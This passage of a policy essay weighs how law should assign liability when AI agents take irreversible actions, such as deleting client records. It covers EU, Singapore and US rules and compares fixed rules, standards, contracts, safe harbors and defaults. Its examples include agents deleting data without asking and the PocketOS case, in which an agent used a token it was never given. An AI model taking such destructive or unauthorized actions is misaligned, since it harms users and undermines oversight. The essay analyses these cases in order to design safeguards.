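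The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, also gave designers more time to comply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

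### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, unusual behavior, and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. One sample control is to have the agent summarize its understanding of the task and ask for clarification before it starts. If the human supervisor is unreachable, the system should deny the action by default.

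IMDA also advises organizations to measure whether human reviewers are still checking what they approve. A reviewer who almost never rejects anything, or who answers very quickly, may have stopped reading the requests. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

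American guidance is also voluntary and concentrates on limits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to restrict each agent's access to what its task needs, state the task's scope and limits clearly, and be able to stop the agent quickly. None of its ten design controls has the agent ask when the scope is unclear, so the operator is responsible for making it clear.

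However, the document's definition of an incident includes uninstructed actions by an agent that break "explicit or implicit" policies. So an operator can't dismiss the loss of its client records by saying no written rule prohibited deleting them.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also asked for public comments by March 2026 on the security of AI agents, including human supervision and when an agent should escalate a decision. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how systems establish which agent is acting and what it may do. Those controls are relevant to cases like PocketOS, where an agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

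### Two American liability measures

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The storage agent's designer couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent chose the folders itself, but could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was partly at fault. Because the law also covers firms that use agents, a business like PocketOS couldn't blame the agent's autonomy if its own customers sued.

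The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and developers would have less freedom to limit their liability by contract. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it before then. It would give users a clearer way to sue, but it wouldn't specify when an agent has to ask.

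| Law or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | What it demands of an agent's designer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | In force in 49 states and the District of Columbia | No fixed step, but users can undo their own errors if they had no chance to prevent or correct them |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | The safety people are entitled to expect, by whatever means |
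| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The ability to intervene, for high-risk systems |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Asking, restraint and the ability to intervene |
| Joint practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Restraint and the ability to intervene |
| California's AB 316 | In force | None of these, but it removes a defense |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | No fixed step, but liability for defective design |

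Only Singapore's voluntary guidance covers asking in any detail. The binding laws either concern the ability to intervene or leave courts to decide what a safe design includes.

### The case for a fixed rule

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A rule settles most questions before anyone acts, while a standard leaves them for a court to decide afterwards. Rules are harder to write but easier to apply, so they make most sense when the same situation comes up very often.

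Agents delete things very often. If the law required confirmation before any irreversible step, a designer would know before launch what to build. An auditor could check a million tasks with a short program that looks for an approval before each deletion, without judging whether the agent read its instructions sensibly.

Small losses also favor a rule. If what an agent destroys is worth $2,000 on average, few users will hire a lawyer over it, so courts will seldom hold the designer to a standard. A regulator can enforce a rule without a user having to sue.

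A rule would also help the users who do sue. Under the 1998 Restatement on product liability, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Compliance counts in the designer's favor but doesn't rule out a defect.

Read literally, a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would cover too much. An agent that converts a spreadsheet may create and permanently delete dozens of temporary files, and it would need approval for each deletion. Singapore's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, so if that list became law, an agent that answers routine emails would need approval for every reply. People who got that many prompts would soon stop reading them.

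The same rule would allow harm that someone can technically reverse. An agent could switch off a car rental firm's booking page on a Saturday morning, and the firm could restore it with one click on Monday but would already have lost a weekend's customers. A legislature could address this by defining an irreversible step as one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. That definition is sensible, but somebody would have to decide what cost is acceptable, which turns the rule back into a standard.

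### The case for a standard

A reasonableness standard avoids these problems because it lets courts consider how much a mistake would matter. The human duties to inquire mostly work this way, and they adapted when the telex replaced letters without anyone rewriting a statute. Agent technology changes faster. A legislature writing a rule in early 2025 might well have required an approval button, before experiments showed how many people approve dangerous commands.

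A standard also gives designers a reason to improve their designs. A designer who makes deletions recoverable could reasonably drop many confirmation prompts, while a rule requiring confirmation would force the designer to keep them.

The weakness of leaving the question to courts is that designers learn slowly what the law requires, from decisions about products that may no longer exist. In the meantime, some may add far too many prompts out of caution, and others may add none and hope that nobody sues. Juries also know the outcome when they judge a design, which can make an unlucky guess look careless.

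Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) tries to make the standard more predictable. It raises the question of whether the user should have written a better prompt or the developer should have built an agent that handles ambiguous ones. It proposes five levels of autonomy, with more liability shifting to developers at each higher level, and guidelines on reasonable care for both users and developers. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars, which generally protects the person in the driver's seat from blame for how the car drives itself. The car can hand control back, but only with adequate time or warning.

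The idea of a handover applies well to agents. A message sent to a sleeping user doesn't put that user back in control, so it shouldn't shift the blame to them. The five levels are less helpful, because the case for asking depends far more on the action than on the level of autonomy. An agent may be equally autonomous when it renames a file and when it deletes a database.

Designers can also turn a standard into rules of their own. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself or with the person who made them. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such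 as changes to live systems. A court could examine a record of these decisions much more easily than a designer's general claim to have been careful.

### The case for contract and choice

The third view is that the law should leave the matter to buyers and sellers. A programmer working in a sandbox and a firm storing medical files want different agents, and each knows its own work better than a legislature does. Buyers could choose between a fast agent that rarely asks and a slower one with more protection.

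In the hypothetical fleet, mistaken deletions cost 40 cents per task. The precise gate and the archive cut that to 16 cents, and the questions take up 10 cents' worth of users' time. If the designer promised to pay for mistaken deletions, using both would save it 24 cents per task. It would then have a strong reason to build them, without a court having to decide what was reasonable.

This is realistic for a large business. IMDA advises organizations to settle security arrangements and performance guarantees in their contracts with suppliers. If an outside agent lacks the right controls, IMDA advises them to restrict what the agent can access or consider a different one.

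A small firm usually has to accept standard terms, and it can't easily compare how often different agents misread instructions. Software terms commonly cap the seller's liability at the price of the subscription. A firm paying $30 a month might recover a few hundred dollars after losing records worth $50,000.

Contracts also don't protect outsiders who never agreed to them. The law already limits some of what the parties can agree to. Sellers can't contract out of section 10, and the European Union's directive bars terms that limit the designer's liability to an injured person.

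### Three jobs

In the storage account, the fixed rule would stop the agent from erasing the old folders without approval. But the user might well approve, and the client records would then be lost even though the designer had obeyed the rule. The rule would also have the useful effect of giving the designer a reason to build an archive, since moving files there is reversible and needs no prompt. If the archive empties itself after 30 days, however, the files are still permanently deleted, and the rule would have to specify whether that deletion needs its own approval.

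A reasonableness standard works better here, because a court could consider whether the agent told the user what the folders contained. The firm would still have to pay for a lawsuit. Under contract alone, the firm would probably bear almost the whole loss.

Suppose a firm has an agent merge duplicate entries in its customer database overnight. Merging overwrites one of the two entries. By 2 a.m. the agent has merged the exact matches and found 300 pairs that might be the same person or two different people, such as a father and son with the same name.

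The effect of a confirmation rule depends on what counts as confirmation. If the user can approve all merges in advance, the rule adds no protection for the 300 doubtful pairs, but if each merge needs its own approval, the agent can't do the job overnight. A good rule would let the user approve exact matches at six in the evening and make the agent leave the rest until morning. Legislators could write such a rule for customer databases, but not for every job people will give an agent.

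A contract works best for this job because the firm deliberately bought an overnight agent, knows what its data is worth, and can agree on the limits before staff leave for the night. A court applying a standard would probably reach the same result, but the designer couldn't be sure of that in advance.

The security fix is the hardest test. At 3 a.m., an agent that looks after a car rental firm's server discovers a security flaw that attackers are already using elsewhere. The fix permanently converts the firm's database to a new format, and there is no time to copy the database first. Nobody will answer a message until eight. Suppose the attackers have a 10% chance of getting in each hour and would do $200,000 of damage. The fix has a 2% chance of corrupting data worth $30,000. Taking the server offline would cost $4,000 an hour in lost bookings.

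| What the agent does at 3 a.m. | Expected loss | Does the fixed rule require approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the fix | $600 | Yes |
| Takes the server offline until 8 a.m. | $20,000 | No |
| Leaves it running until 8 a.m. | About $82,000 | No |

The rule blocks the best option and allows the two worse ones. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but an agent that can declare an emergency can excuse almost anything, so someone would have to apply a reasonableness standard afterwards to judge whether the emergency was real.

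The standard works well in this case, because a court would make the same comparison as the table. A contract could also work, if the firm agreed beforehand on what the agent may do when nobody answers. But a small rental business may never have thought about it, and the customers whose card details are on the server have no say in the contract.

### A safe harbor for agents that pass a test

The law could keep the general standard and add a safe harbor, which would let designers know in advance that they have met it. A designer whose agent passes a published test would get legal protection, such as a presumption that the designer took reasonable care.

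The AI Act contains a similar safe harbor. If a high-risk system conforms to official European technical standards, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. This gives no certainty until the relevant standards are finished, and the work is late. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

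The size of the tests is another problem. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent test tasks, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The break-even error rate for deleting the client records without asking is one in 9,000, so an agent would need to complete about 27,000 tasks without a mistake to show that its rate is lower. A perfect run on all 2,208 prompts in UnderSpecBench would show a rate below about one in 740 at best. The evidence would be weaker in practice because the prompts are variations on 69 tasks and so aren't independent.

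Safeguards in the harness are much easier to certify than the model's judgment. An inspector can confirm fairly quickly that the delete tool moves files to an archive, that the agent can't empty the archive, and that the user gets a message before anything expires. IMDA suggests considering fixed controls in the system over written instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. A safe harbor could therefore start with a short list of such safeguards and leave questions about the model's judgment to the courts until better tests exist.

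The test would also need to count interruptions, or a designer could pass with an agent that asks about everything. It should cover the model and harness together, and a pass should expire when either changes substantially. The presumption should also be rebuttable, so that a designer that has learned of repeated deletions among its customers can't rely on a certificate from the year before.

### A default that users can switch off only knowingly

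The law could instead require the protection to be on by default and let users turn it off. A programmer working in a sandbox could do that in a few seconds, and a firm that never opens the settings would still be protected from an agent deleting its archive.

Much depends on what "knowingly" means. A box ticked at installation, next to twenty others, is very weak evidence that the user knew what they were agreeing to. A user who reads "This agent will be able to erase files permanently, and nobody will be able to recover them" and then types the name of the folder has made a real choice, which should cover only that folder.

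Approval should probably also expire. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, limits approval to edit files to one session, while approval for a shell command can last permanently for a project. The opposite might be safer, since a shell command can usually do more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking again if an approved command looks suspicious.

A user who knowingly switches off a safeguard can bear some of the loss even without agreeing to waive liability. The European Union's directive, for example, doesn't let a contract exclude the designer's liability, but it allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault. Switching off a clearly explained safeguard could count as fault. Compensation for outsiders wouldn't be reduced on this ground, because they didn't switch off the safeguard.

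The main weakness of a default is that people change it, as many Claude Code users do with permission checks. An archive is more likely to stay on, because users hardly notice it until they need it.

### Making the designer prevent or correct mistakes

These ideas could be combined by following Section 10. The law could make the designer pay when an agent misreads an instruction and destroys something, unless the user had a real chance to prevent or correct the loss. A question would count as a chance to prevent it if it identified what the user stood to lose, and a recovery period would count as a chance to correct it if the agent told the user what it had moved and when the period would end. An ordinary approval button wouldn't be enough, so this rule would be stricter than what Section 10's drafters had in mind in 1999.

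For the storage account, this would be as predictable as a fixed rule, and the designer could comply without making the agent ask anything. The overnight agent could merge the exact matches and keep the overwritten entries for a month. If the user's own carelessness contributed to the loss, a court could reduce the payment. Users who need files permanently deleted could still get that by naming them.

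In the security fix example, however, the designer would face an expected bill of $600 if its agent installed the fix, and nothing if the agent waited and the attackers got in. The designer would therefore have a reason to build agents that wait, even though waiting is by far the worst option for the rental firm. So the general duty of reasonable care would still have to cover harm from doing nothing, and a court would have to decide case by case when an agent should have acted without an answer.
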